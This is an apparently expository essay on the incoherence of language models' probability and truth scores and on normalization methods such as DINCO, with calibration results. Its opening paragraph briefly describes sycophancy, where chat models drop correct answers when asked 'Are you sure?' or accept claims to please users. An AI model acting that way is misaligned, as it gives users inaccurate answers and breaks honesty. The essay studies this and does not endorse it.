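Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute large totals to suggestibility. They argue that when a model has little information about a topic, merely stating a claim in the prompt raises the claim's score. They compare this with how people's memories, especially children's, change to match what others suggest. They also compare it with sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to go along with the user, for example by abandoning an answer when asked "Are you sure?" A model trained to please its users might accept a claim simply because it can't refute it.

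If this explanation is right, exclusive answers should have large totals on unfamiliar topics and totals near one on familiar ones. Negation pairs should behave similarly, because the prompt states the negation as a claim too. A model with no information about the topic might score both a claim and its negation at 0.7, for a sum of 1.4.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin found larger average totals for questions that a model had answered incorrectly, but a constant lean towards "yes" predicts the same result. A lean of 1 gave a total of 2.02 when five answers were equally likely and 1.09 when one was much more likely than the rest, with no change in how the model treats unfamiliar claims. Their result is therefore good evidence that totals grow with uncertainty, but not that suggestion is the reason.

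Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that answers got higher scores when they were presented as the model's own than when they appeared in the user's message. This counts against the explanation that models accept claims out of deference to the user, which would predict the opposite. It doesn't count against suggestibility in general, because the prompt stated the answer in both cases.

Chat training may make models more responsive to what a prompt tells them. Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and told them that either 20 or 80 per cent of the texts came from an AI. For an ideal reasoner whose other evidence stayed the same, changing 20 to 80 should add ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds of "AI". In six base models it added between 0.18 and 1.40. After chat training, it added too much in five of the six, between 3.67 and 10.93. Part of this is a change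 of scale, since chat training made the log-odds more extreme in general. A statistic about the texts is also a more legitimate reason to change one's mind than an unsupported claim.

Two experiments could separate suggestibility from a lean. The first is to ask the model about the same unfamiliar claim twice, once with "Is it true?" and once with "Is it false?" If the model's credence is 0.5, a lean of 1 towards "yes" gives "yes" a probability of 0.73 both times, a sum of 1.46. A suggestion that makes the claim seem more likely gives "yes" a probability of 0.73 for "Is it true?" and 0.27 for "Is it false?", a sum of one. But Huang's results for Luna show that a model can also have a constant preference for the affirmative verdict, and a constant preference for "true" would give the same result as suggestibility in this experiment.

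A second experiment would deal with that by comparing cases where the model knows the chances with cases where it is ignorant. The experimenter would tell the model that someone has rolled a fair die and ask, in separate prompts, whether it landed on each of the six numbers. The experimenter would then invent a person, list the same six possible birth years in every prompt, say that exactly one is right, and ask about each year separately. Both sets of prompts should include a statement that the experimenter chose which number or year to ask about at random, so that the choice of question gives no evidence about the answer.

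With a constant lean of 1 towards "true", each of the die's six numbers would get 0.35, for a total of 2.11. The six years would also total 2.11 if the model treated them as equally likely, and less if it favoured some, because a lean inflates the total most when the answers are equally likely. A constant lean therefore can't make the total higher for the years than for the die, but suggestibility can, because the model has information about the chances for the die and none about the invented person.

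### A pull towards the middle

A model might also avoid extreme numbers, so that its low probabilities come out too high and its high ones too low. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found signs of this in the stated probabilities of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models. They took 24 pairs of events, such as the weather being rainy and being cold on a random day in England in 2025. For each pair they asked about the single events and several combinations in separate prompts. They then combined the answers into eight expressions that should all equal zero, such as

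P(A) + P(B) - P(A and B) - P(A or B)

P(A) + P(B and not A) - P(A or B)

The first expression has as many plus terms as minus terms, and the models' answers for expressions like it added up to nearly zero on average. The second has one extra plus term, and expressions like it came out above zero. Expressions with two extra plus terms were even further from zero. People show the same pattern. Larger models came closer to zero, but none was coherent.

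Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment that Zhu had developed with other psychologists. It supposes that people judge how probable an event is by imagining N cases and counting how often the event occurs. Since a small sample is unreliable, they add b imaginary cases in which it occurs and b in which it doesn't. If the underlying credence is p, the average estimate is

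(Np + b)/(N + 2b).

With N = 10 and b = 1, the formula becomes (10p + 1)/12, so a credence of 0 becomes 0.083 and a credence of 1 becomes 0.917. Because the underlying credences are coherent, the parts that contain p cancel in each of the eight expressions, leaving 1/12 for every extra plus term.

A negation pair still sums to one, since (10p + 1)/12 + (10(1 - p) + 1)/12 = 12/12. But five mutually exclusive and exhaustive answers sum to (10 + 5)/12 = 1.25, and ten sum to 1.67. Unlike the excess from a lean, this excess doesn't depend on the model's knowledge. Five answers total 1.25 whether the model assigns them equal probabilities or assigns all the probability to one.

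Costello and Watts proposed a rival explanation in 2014, that people misread some of their samples at random, counting an event that occurred as one that didn't, or the reverse. If the chance of misreading a sample is 1/12, the average estimate is again (10p + 1)/12. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results don't decide between the two theories. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because, on certain assumptions, we can describe next-token prediction as a form of Bayesian inference.

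This reason isn't very convincing, because Bayesian inference doesn't by itself produce incoherence. A Bayesian who knew there were five exclusive answers would divide the two imaginary cases among all five, adding 0.4 to the count for each. The estimates would then sum to (10 + 2)/12 = 1. The excess arises only if the model starts from even odds for every answer separately, and describing next-token prediction as Bayesian doesn't explain why the model would do that.

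A pull towards the middle also can't explain the largest totals of truth scores. It can't raise an answer's score above 0.5 if the model's credence in that answer is below 0.5, so the average total for a list of ten can't exceed five. But when Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked Qwen3-8B about the cello case, eight of the ten answers scored above 0.8. The theory is more plausible for stated probabilities, especially when the prompt encourages moderate numbers, as Freedman and Toni's did. But it still predicts no average gap for a negation pair, so it can't fully explain the high failure rates they found.

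Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, describes a similar pattern in people. It says that we judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, and that each description brings to mind a certain amount of support. The judged probability of A against the alternative is

support for A / (support for A + support for the alternative).

The judgments for A and not-A therefore sum to one. But a description such as "some other lake" covers many lakes at once, and it gets less support than those lakes would if listed separately. Suppose each of five answers has a support of 1, but the other four have a combined support of 2 instead of 4 when one phrase covers them all. Each answer then gets 1/3, and the five judgments sum to 1.67. If the prompt names the four rivals, their combined support rises to 4, each answer gets 1/5, and the sum falls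 to one. The Bayesian Sampler does not predict this fall, so comparing prompts with and without the rivals named would help to distinguish the two explanations.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the percentages that people and 19 language models attach to words such as "likely" and "unlikely". The percentages for these two words summed to 85 for people and about 96 for the models. If a model first classes a claim as likely and its negation as unlikely, and only then turns the words into numbers, this alone could make its stated probabilities sum to slightly less than one.

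### Telling the causes apart

Random noise is a poor explanation for large average errors. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.07 for the sum of a negation pair and 0.16 for the sum of ten answers. Most of this error cancels when we average over many questions, but some remains for long lists because a score that should be 0 can only be too high.

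Badly written items cause errors that repeating the prompt won't remove, and the same items should cause errors in many different models. Several causes can also act at once, and their effects may cancel out. A single average gap is therefore weak evidence for any one cause, and changing one factor at a time gives more useful evidence.

| Cause | Claim and its negation | Exclusive answers | Distinguishing sign |
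|---|---|---|---|
| Lean towards "yes" | Above 1, most for uncertain claims | Above 1, most when no answer stands out | "Yes" to both "Is it true?" and "Is it false?" |
| Lean towards "no" | Below 1, most for uncertain claims | Total too low | "No" to both questions |
| "Not" has too little effect | Above 1 for accepted claims, below 1 for rejected ones | No effect | Gap shrinks when the wording avoids "not" |
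| Suggestibility | Above 1 for unfamiliar claims | Above 1 for unfamiliar topics | Higher total for unknown facts than for a die |
| Pull towards the middle | 1 on average | Above 1 for three or more exhaustive answers, even if the model knows the right one | Unlikely answers score too high, but not above 0.5 |
| Packed alternatives (support theory) | 1 | Above 1 for three or more exhaustive answers | Total falls when the prompt lists the rivals |
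| Random noise | Errors in both directions | Errors in both directions, with a small upward drift in long lists | Scores change when the prompt is repeated |
| Badly written items | Below 1 if both claims can be false, above 1 if both can be true | Above 1 if answers overlap or repeat | Error disappears after rewriting |

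## Which ways of normalizing restore the sums, and how do they differ?

Any joint normalization makes the scores add up correctly, but different rules give different scores. If a model gives A 0.8 and not-A 0.5, dividing each score by their sum gives A 0.615, and subtracting the same amount from both gives it 0.65. Averaging the log-odds of A implied by each score gives it 0.667. To choose between these rules, we need to know which errors each is certain to reduce and which faults in the scores it would undo.

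### Three repairs for a pair

Let a be the score for A and b the score for not-A. Division keeps the ratio between the two scores:

P(A) = a / (a + b) = 0.8 / 1.3 = 0.615

Subtraction takes half the complement gap from each score:

P(A) = a - (a + b - 1) / 2 = 0.8 - 0.15 = 0.65

Averaging two estimates for A also gives 0.65. The first is the model's score for A, 0.8, and the second is the 0.5 implied by its score of 0.5 for not-A. The formula simplifies to (a + (1 - b)) / 2.

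We can also average the two estimates as odds. The odds are 4 to 1 for 0.8 and 1 to 1 for 0.5, and the square root of their product gives 2 to 1, or 0.667. This amounts to averaging log-odds:

ln(P(A) / (1 - P(A))) = ½ [ln(a / (1 - a)) + ln((1 - b) / b)]

Paleka and colleagues derive this formula from betting, where it gives the price to which their trader moves A to guarantee the largest profit. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) derives both averages by finding the closest coherent pair. Measuring closeness by squared differences gives 0.65, while using relative entropy, which is based on logarithms, gives 0.667.

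Division has a defect when we apply it to a pair, because the result depends on whether we use the scores for "true" or for "false". After single-query normalization, the model's scores for "false" are 0.2 for A and 0.5 for not-A. Dividing these by their sum gives A a 0.2 / 0.7 chance of being false, and so a credence of 0.714, instead of the 0.615 we get from the scores for "true". Subtraction and log-odds averaging each give the same result with either word.

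### What each repair guarantees

The table shows the total penalty for the pair, first by squared error and then by the logarithmic score. The logarithmic penalty for a claim is -ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct verdict, true or false.

| Credences in A, not-A | Squared, A true | Squared, A false | Logarithmic, A true | Logarithmic, A false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired: 0.80, 0.50 | 0.290 | 0.890 | 0.916 | 2.303 |
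| Division: 0.615, 0.385 | 0.296 | 0.757 | 0.971 | 1.911 |
| Subtraction: 0.65, 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 | 0.862 | 2.100 |
| Log-odds: 0.667, 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.889 | 0.811 | 2.197 |

Division increases both penalties if A is true and greatly reduces them if A is false. It may still do well on average, but it isn't guaranteed to improve any given pair. Subtraction always lowers the squared error, here by 0.045 whichever claim is true. Log-odds averaging always lowers the logarithmic penalty, here by 0.105 in both cases.

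Both guarantees come from Predd and colleagues' proof of their theorem. Every proper scoring rule has a matching measure of distance between sets of credences. Moving an incoherent set to the nearest coherent set by that measure, which is called projection, lowers the penalty by at least the distance moved, whatever the facts are. The logarithmic score needs extra care when a credence is exactly 0 or 1. Subtraction is the projection for squared error, and log-odds averaging is the projection for the logarithmic score.

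Subtraction also lowers the logarithmic penalty for every incoherent pair, which is more than the theorem guarantees. This is because the ordinary average of two unequal numbers is always larger than the square root of their product. Log-odds averaging, by contrast, can increase the squared error. For scores of 0.99 and 0.5, it gives A 0.909, and if A is false the squared error rises from 1.23 to 1.65. But it gives the largest guaranteed reduction in the logarithmic penalty of any method, 0.105 in our earlier example compared with 0.055 for subtraction.

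### Matching the repair to the fault

Guaranteeing that a rule will improve a credence somewhat is much weaker than guaranteeing that it will recover the credence the model would have reported without the fault. Each rule can recover that credence for only one kind of fault.

Suppose a model's credence in A is 0.8, and a lean towards "yes" adds 1 to the log-odds of every score. A then scores 0.916 and not-A scores 0.405. Averaging log-odds recovers 0.8, because the lean raises the estimate of A from A's own score and lowers the estimate from not-A's score by the same amount. Subtraction gives 0.756 and division gives 0.694. If the lean had instead added the same amount to both probabilities, subtraction would have recovered 0.8.

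Wang and Stengel-Eskin justify division by assuming that a model's suggestibility multiplies its credences in related claims by one shared factor, since those claims all draw on the same small body of knowledge. Dividing by the total then cancels the factor. But the assumption can't hold for confident judgments, because a factor of 1.3 would turn a credence of 0.9 into 1.17, above the maximum of 1. The assumption is more plausible for a long list of answers that all get similarly low credences.

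None of the three rules corrects for a model that overlooks "not". If A and not-A both score 0.9, all three give A 0.5, which discards a judgment that may have been good. If independent evidence suggests that the negated prompt is the problem, it makes sense to give the positive prompt more weight. With weights of three quarters on A's score (0.9) and one quarter on one minus the score for not-A (0.1), the average is 0.7. All three rules also leave a pair unchanged if it already sums to one, even if both scores have been pulled too close to 0.5.

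Log-odds averaging is sensitive to small differences between scores very close to 0 or 1. If A scores 0.9999 and not-A 0.999, subtraction gives A 0.50, which seems reasonable for a model that accepts both claims. Log-odds averaging gives A 0.76, because the odds are about 10,000 to 1 for A and only 1,000 to 1 for not-A. The difference in the last decimal places could be meaningful or an accident of wording. If both claims score exactly 1, the log-odds formula is undefined, so anyone using it has to cap the scores first, and the choice of cap affects the result.

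### Several exclusive answers

Suppose exactly one of three answers is correct and the model scores them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, for a total of 2.0. Division halves each score. Subtraction spreads the excess of 1.0 evenly, taking a third from each. In general, for n answers with scores sᵢ and a total of S:

division: pᵢ = sᵢ / S

subtraction: pᵢ = sᵢ - (S - 1) / n

Log-odds averaging extends to longer lists by lowering every answer's log-odds by the same amount, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. No simple formula gives this amount for three or more answers, but a computer can find it by trial and error. Here it is 1.68. Like the version for pairs, this rule is the projection for the logarithmic score and exactly removes a constant lean.

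It is easy to confuse with a simpler rule, normalizing the odds:

pᵢ = oᵢ / (o₁ + ... + oₙ), where oᵢ = sᵢ / (1 - sᵢ)

The three scores have odds of 9, 1.5 and 1, which sum to 11.5, so the top answer gets 9 / 11.5 = 0.78.

| Rule | Repaired scores | Squared error if the first answer is correct | If the second is | If the third is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.620 | 1.220 | 1.420 |
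| Division | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.455 | 0.755 | 0.855 |
| Subtraction | 0.57, 0.27, 0.17 | 0.287 | 0.887 | 1.087 |
| Equal log-odds shift | 0.63, 0.22, 0.16 | 0.212 | 1.028 | 1.150 |
| Normalized odds | 0.78, 0.13, 0.09 | 0.072 | 1.376 | 1.463 |

Division lowers the squared error here whichever answer is correct, though it isn't guaranteed to do so in general. Normalizing the odds helps a great deal if the answer the model rates most probable is correct, and does harm if it isn't.

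This happens because normalizing the odds treats the scores as independent evidence. If three unrelated events had probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and we learned that exactly one of them had happened, the probability that it was the first would be 0.78. But a model's scores for rival answers aren't unrelated. One answer may score low only because another scores high, and the rule then counts the same judgment twice. For example, it turns the coherent pair 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.94 and 0.06. By Predd and colleagues' theorem, no change to a coherent set can lower the penalty in every case, so a rule that alters coherent scores risks a higher penalty when the sums need no correction. For our original pair, 0.8 for A and 0.5 for not-A, the rule leaves A at 0.8 and lowers not-A to 0.2.

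On lists of answers, subtraction can produce negative numbers. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.05 add up to 0.55 more than one, and subtracting 0.183 from each would leave the last answer with -0.133. The nearest coherent set is 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which takes 0.25 from each of the first two scores and sets the last to zero. This still lowers the squared error whichever answer is correct. But a probability of zero means that the answer is impossible, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a score of 0.05, and the logarithmic penalty is infinite if that answer is correct. Division and the log-odds rules never turn a positive score into zero.

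### Incomplete lists and duplicates

When the list may not contain the correct answer, a total below one needs no repair. If three lakes score 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, dividing by their total of 0.7 would raise the top answer to 0.57 for no reason. Wang and Stengel-Eskin therefore divide by the total only when it exceeds one:

pᵢ = sᵢ / max(1, S)

The same condition works for subtraction and the log-odds shift. The guarantees also hold when every listed answer is wrong. For example, if three answers are scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and all are wrong, subtraction cuts the squared error from 1.42 to 0.42.

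This solution is less satisfactory when the total is above one, because the repaired scores then sum to exactly one and leave nothing for unlisted answers. A model that accepts every candidate probably has little information about the question, and that is when the correct answer is most likely to be missing from the list. Adding "none of these" as an option and asking the model about it separately avoids this problem. If that option scores 0.4, the total rises from 2.0 to 2.4, and division gives the top answer 0.375 instead of 0.45 and reserves 0.167 for unlisted answers. The result depends on how well the model judges "none of these".

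Duplicate answers distort every normalization rule. Suppose the answer scored 0.9 appears twice in different words, raising the total from 2.0 to 2.9. Dividing by the total then gives each copy 0.31, down from 0.45. One copy's score makes the model seem much less sure of the answer than before, but the copies add up to 0.62, which makes it seem more sure. A duplicate of a rival answer also lowers the top score. Merging the copies first, or giving each a fractional weight as Wang and Stengel-Eskin do, returns the total to 2.0.

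Another defensible treatment is to keep both copies and require them to have the same probability. The nearest coherent set by squared error is then 0.7 for the duplicated answer and 0.2 and 0.1 for the others, compared with 0.57, 0.27 and 0.17 after merging. The duplicated answer keeps more of its score because two readings of 0.9 count as twice as much evidence about the model's credence as one. That is reasonable only if the wordings differ enough for their errors to be independent, so a difference in punctuation, such as one comma, is not enough.

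### Many related claims

Repairing each sum separately can break another. Suppose three exclusive and exhaustive answers score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their negations score 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. The answers sum to one, but the first answer and its negation sum to only 0.8. Subtraction repairs that pair by adding 0.1 to each score, which raises the answer to 0.6 and makes the three answers sum to 1.1. We can repair all the sums together, with the smallest total squared change to the scores, in two steps. We first average each answer's score with one minus its negation's score, which gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. We then subtract the excess equally from the three answers, which gives 0.567, 0.267 and 0.167, and set each negation's score to one minus its answer's score.

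Other logical relations need a more general method. We list every possible world, meaning every combination of truth values that the claims allow, and assign the worlds weights that sum to one. A claim's probability is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. We then search for the weights that bring these probabilities closest to the model's scores.

The person who gives a die a 0.4 chance of landing on six and a 0.3 chance of landing on an even number gives the negations 0.6 and 0.7. Each pair sums to 1, but the judgments conflict because a six can't be more likely than an even number. There are three possible worlds: a six, a two or four, and an odd number. The weights on these worlds that best fit the four judgments by squared error are 0.35, 0 and 0.65. They remove the conflict by giving 0.35 to both "six" and "even" and 0.65 to both negations.

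The linear program that Andrews and Sarkar use to measure guaranteed profit can also make this kind of repair. The sums can be restored without changing any probability by more than the guaranteed profit, and no smaller limit would work. In the example where 0.4000 and 0.3833 should have summed to 0.8167, the program raises the first two by 0.0111 and lowers the third by the same amount, so that 0.4111 and 0.3944 sum to 0.8056 (with rounding). But because it minimizes only the largest change, it may also move other probabilities by up to 0.0111 unnecessarily, and there can be many equally good solutions. Squared error is a better basis for a repair because it gives a single answer and comes with the accuracy guarantee.

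The size of the repair also measures incoherence. Dies and colleagues compute the root-mean-square change needed to reach the nearest coherent set. For our pair of 0.8 and 0.5, that change would be 0.15. They extend the idea to claims that can be true, false or neither. Almost none of the sets they measured were exactly coherent, but most needed only modest changes.

Even the nearest coherent set may not fix the probability of every combination of claims. If two unrelated claims each get 0.5, the probability that both are true could be anything from 0 to 0.5. When *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* needs a single distribution over the worlds, it uses the one with the highest entropy among those that fit. Here, that gives each of the four worlds 0.25.

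How long the search takes depends mainly on the number of worlds. The same paper describes a gradient-descent method (a search that improves the weights in small steps) whose running time grows roughly as nN log(N/ε) for n claims, N worlds and a permitted error of ε. Ten exclusive and exhaustive answers have only ten worlds, so the calculation is instant. Twenty logically unrelated claims have 2²⁰, or about a million. Andrews and Sarkar's four ranges of stock returns give 4 worlds for one day and 256 for four days, and ten days would give more than a million. Some methods avoid listing all the worlds in many cases, but no method is likely to be fast in every case. If a model gives a complicated logical formula a probability of 1, checking whether that is coherent means finding out whether the formula can be true at all, which is known to be a hard problem.

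Conditional probabilities complicate this further because they must obey a product rule. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to rain tomorrow, 0.5 to a match being cancelled if it rains, and 0.4 to both rain and cancellation. Given the first two probabilities, the third should be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Paleka and colleagues' formula changes the three to about 0.547, 0.586 and 0.320, and the trader earns 0.026 whether it rains and the match is cancelled, it rains and the match goes ahead, or it stays dry. They found no usable formula for more complicated relations, so they adjust all the probabilities gradually, keeping the trader's profit equal in every outcome, until no further profit is possible.

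### Repairing a forecaster

All these methods repair a fixed set of scores. A working system gets one question at a time, so it has to write the related questions itself, ask the model about all of them and return only the repaired score for the original. Paleka and colleagues built such a system, ArbitrageForecaster. Its answers aren't automatically consistent with each other. Suppose a claim scores 0.5, a paraphrase of it 0.6, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. The system averages the first two scores when asked about the claim, returning about 0.55, but averages the last two when asked about the paraphrase, returning about 0.65.

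Applying the procedure repeatedly to its own output made forecasts more consistent with their negations but less consistent in other ways. With GPT-4o mini and questions based on news articles, one round of repair reduced the share of negation pairs that failed from 43 to 33 per cent, and four rounds reduced it to 9 per cent. But the average arbitrage profit on questions that joined two events with "and" rose from 0.006 to 0.035, and the average over all ten kinds of check rose from 0.030 to 0.046. The procedure adjusted each forecast to agree with its negation without keeping it consistent with the other forecasts. Repairing paraphrases instead did not have this effect, and the overall average fell slightly, to 0.026.

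Applying all ten checks to every question would prevent some of this, but it takes 49 model calls per question, and each extra round multiplies that number by 49. Paleka and colleagues estimated that with GPT-4o mini, one round would cost about two cents per question and four rounds about $2,500.

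## Does normalizing make the scores more accurate?

Normalizing usually improves the scores for a model's answers to factual questions, but the proofs about squared error don't guarantee this for each score. They cover the total error over a set of claims, and a user generally wants one number for one claim. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to a true claim and 0.5 to its negation. Subtracting half the complement gap from each gives 0.7 and 0.3, and the total squared error falls from 0.26 to 0.18. But the error on the claim itself rises from 0.01 to 0.09, because normalizing adjusted an accurate score to fit an inaccurate one. Whether a particular score improves depends on how accurate the model's other scores are, so we need experiments to find out how often it does.

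### How DINCO works

Wang and Stengel-Eskin ran the most detailed experiments, testing DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence). The model generates its own distractors, which are alternatives to the answer it gave. When beam search isn't available but an API returns the most likely tokens, the researchers cut off the main answer where another token was fairly likely, add that token, and have the model finish the new answer. If the API returns only text, they ask the model for a list of guesses.

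The model then scores the main answer and each distractor in separate prompts. Before adding up the scores, DINCO gives every distractor two weights, using the small classifier for entailment and contradiction. For a distractor c,

uniqueness weight = 1 / (the sum, over all distractors, of the probability that the distractor entails c)

contradiction weight = the average of the probability that c contradicts the main answer and the probability that the main answer contradicts c

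The sum in the first formula includes c itself, so a distractor with no duplicates has a uniqueness weight of about 1. The total and the normalized score are then

T = main answer's score + the sum, over all distractors, of (score × uniqueness weight × contradiction weight)

normalized score = main answer's score / max(1, T)

In the question about the cello case, the weighted total of 5.91 reduces the score for "a gun" from 1.00 to 0.17.

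In DINCO's last step, the model answers the question several more times, and the researchers compute the share of all the answers, including the main one, that agree with the main one. If three of five new answers agree, the share is 4/6, or 0.67. The final score is the average of this share and the normalized score, or 0.42 in this example. Agreement between answers might be useful even if a model's truth scores were perfectly coherent, so we have to judge normalization separately from the full method.

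### What it gains

Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared the score for each model's main answer with a language model's verdict on whether the answer was right. The verdicts matched a person's on 96 of 100 TriviaQA answers and 99 of 100 SimpleQA answers. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, and the AUC, where higher is better. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions.

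| Model and questions | ECE, raw truth score | ECE, normalized | ECE, full DINCO | AUC, raw truth score | AUC, normalized | AUC, full DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.387 | 0.084 | 0.177 | 0.720 | 0.806 | 0.835 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 0.189 | 0.168 | 0.044 | 0.826 | 0.845 | 0.864 |
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.300 | 0.218 | 0.121 | 0.702 | 0.791 | 0.817 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.097 | 0.817 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
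| Qwen3-32B, TriviaQA | 0.153 | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3-32B, BioASQ | 0.255 | 0.107 | 0.071 | 0.801 | 0.828 | 0.822 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.089 | 0.644 | 0.729 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.409 | 0.105 | 0.088 | 0.617 | 0.662 | 0.762 |

Normalizing alone lowered the ECE in seven of the eight tests. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the raw scores tended to be far too high, so almost anything that reduced them, perhaps even halving every score, would have lowered the ECE.

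The AUC is a stricter test because it depends only on the order of the scores, which dividing them all by the same number doesn't change. Normalizing raised the AUC in all eight tests, by 0.018 to 0.089. This improvement must come from differences in the totals between questions, so the totals contain information about which answers are wrong.

Part of the reason is that many of the raw scores are tied. Qwen3-8B gave exactly the same truth score to both questions in a third of all TriviaQA pairs, mostly because it was so often certain. Any cut-off that accepted a useful share of the right answers also accepted at least 24 per cent of the wrong ones. DINCO reduced the ties to 0.2 per cent of pairs.

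GPT-4.1's ECE fell the most, but its raw scores were very inaccurate. Their Brier score was 0.549, while always answering 0.5 would give 0.25. Normalizing lowered the Brier score to 0.222, only slightly better than always answering 0.5, and the full method lowered it to 0.183.

Extra computation alone doesn't explain DINCO's advantage over sampling. Agreement between ten samples gave Qwen3-8B an ECE of 0.236 on TriviaQA, and using 100 samples hardly helped. DINCO reached 0.097 with five distractors and five samples, which took about a third more computation than the ten samples.

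A method that needs much less computation does nearly as well in some cases. It uses the probability the model gave the whole answer while generating it, with no further queries. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method was about level with DINCO, with an ECE of 0.098 and an AUC of 0.773. For GPT-4.1, it had a slightly higher AUC (0.800) than DINCO but a far worse ECE (0.263). Wang and Stengel-Eskin report that DINCO's ECE on SimpleQA was 0.092 lower on average, and almost all of that difference comes from GPT-4.1. This simpler method also depends on an answer having one standard wording, so it doesn't extend well to longer texts.

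### When dividing by the total helps

Here are four invented cases in which a model gives its main answer 0.95.

| What the model knows | Main answer is | Scores of three rivals | Total | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It knows the answer | right | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| It has no idea and accepts anything plausible | wrong | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 3.50 | 0.27 |
| It has a firm misconception | wrong | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.94 |
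| It knows the answer but is too generous to rivals | right | 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 | 2.50 | 0.38 |

The raw score is the same in all four cases. Dividing by the total corrects the score in the second case, where the same inflation affects the main answer and its rivals. It cannot correct a misconception, because scores can be coherent and still wrong. For example, a model that confuses the largest lake with the deepest may give Lake Superior 0.95 and reject Baikal and Tanganyika. In the last case, normalizing makes a good score much worse.

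Whether normalizing helps overall therefore depends on how common each case is. The second case seems to outweigh the fourth for most of the models tested, because totals tend to be higher for wrong answers. The fourth still occurs, since totals above one were common even for right answers.

Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA seems to be an example. Normalizing raised its ECE from 0.153 to 0.194 and its Brier score from 0.158 to 0.169. Dividing by a total of one or more cannot raise a score, so the rise in ECE means some scores ended up too low. The normalized scores were worse as probabilities but still ranked the answers better, with the AUC rising from 0.862 to 0.880. On the biomedical questions, where the same model's raw scores were further from its accuracy, normalizing more than halved the ECE.

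### Where DINCO fails

Without the weights, normalizing made Qwen3-8B's scores on TriviaQA less accurate than the raw scores. ECE rose from 0.240 to 0.358, and the Brier score and AUC also got worse. This is probably because the list of answers to an easy question contains many rewordings of the right one, so normalizing does the most damage to scores on the questions the model answers most reliably.

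The results also vary with the classifier that supplies the weights. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tried four classifiers, and the ECE for Qwen3-8B after normalizing ranged from 0.114 to 0.171. The full method's ECE varied less, from 0.088 to 0.108, because the normalized score makes up only half of its final score.

Averaging in the agreement between sampled answers doesn't always improve calibration. For Qwen3-1.7B, normalizing alone gave an ECE of 0.084, and the full method, DINCO, raised it to 0.177. This model's agreement scores were poorly calibrated (an ECE of 0.233), perhaps because a small model can repeat the same wrong answer many times. DINCO still ranked the model's answers better than normalizing alone did, with an AUC of 0.835 compared with 0.806.

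The evidence is less clear when the scores are stated probabilities. After normalizing, GPT-4.1's stated probabilities on SimpleQA had an AUC of 0.607. Wang and Stengel-Eskin give no result for them before normalizing, and the 0.644 in the table is for truth scores, so there is no matching baseline. They do report a baseline for the four smaller open models on TriviaQA, where normalizing improved the ECE, the Brier score and the AUC for all four. For example, Qwen3-8B's AUC rose from 0.791 to 0.870.

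In one matched comparison, normalizing did make the scores worse at separating true claims from false ones. The researchers also tested individual claims from biographies that the models had written. On these, normalizing Qwen3-8B's stated probabilities lowered the AUC from 0.749 to 0.693, though it also lowered the ECE from 0.327 to 0.181, bringing the probabilities closer to the model's accuracy on average.

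Even without a baseline, GPT-4.1's normalized stated probabilities are poor. Their Brier score was 0.270, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. In the example about the Mufti of Tunisia, the stated probabilities added up to 9.56, so normalizing left the main answer with about 0.10. If a model accepts every candidate for most questions, the normalized score mainly reflects the number of candidates.

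### Separate prompts or one prompt?

A joint prompt is a poor test of coherence, but it might still give more accurate numbers than asking about each answer separately and normalizing. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches. A Bayesian network describes how uncertain things depend on each other, such as smoking, lung cancer and the result of a chest X-ray. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that influence it. The researchers had eight models estimate the numbers in these tables for 80 published networks.

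In the separate version, the researchers ask the model for the probability of each possible value in a separate prompt, then divide each probability by their sum. When a variable has only two values, this is the same as repairing a negation pair by division. In the joint version, the model gives the whole distribution at once.

Nafar and colleagues measured how far the models' estimates were from the published tables using Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match and grows quickly when an estimate gives a very low probability to something fairly likely. If the published probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, an estimate of 0.5 and 0.5 has a divergence of 0.28 bits. The separate version had a lower median divergence than the joint version for seven of the eight models. The researchers suggest that when a model answers a joint prompt, the first numbers it writes can bias the later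 ones, and that the task may be too complicated to do all at once.

This supports asking separately and then normalizing, but it doesn't isolate the effect of normalizing, because the study has no accuracy figure for the separate answers before normalizing. The prompts also differed, since only the separate one told the model to make its best guess and to expect to make many estimates. And some of the published tables came from experts' opinions rather than records of what happened.

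Token probabilities did worse than random numbers in this study. The researchers took the probability that the model would write a particular value, such as "True", as the probability of that value. This is probably a poor way to estimate the chance of an uncertain outcome. A model asked whether a smoker will develop lung cancer may be almost certain to answer "no", because that is more likely, even if it would estimate the chance of cancer at 20 per cent. The result doesn't count against truth scores for claims that are already settled, where near-certainty can be correct.

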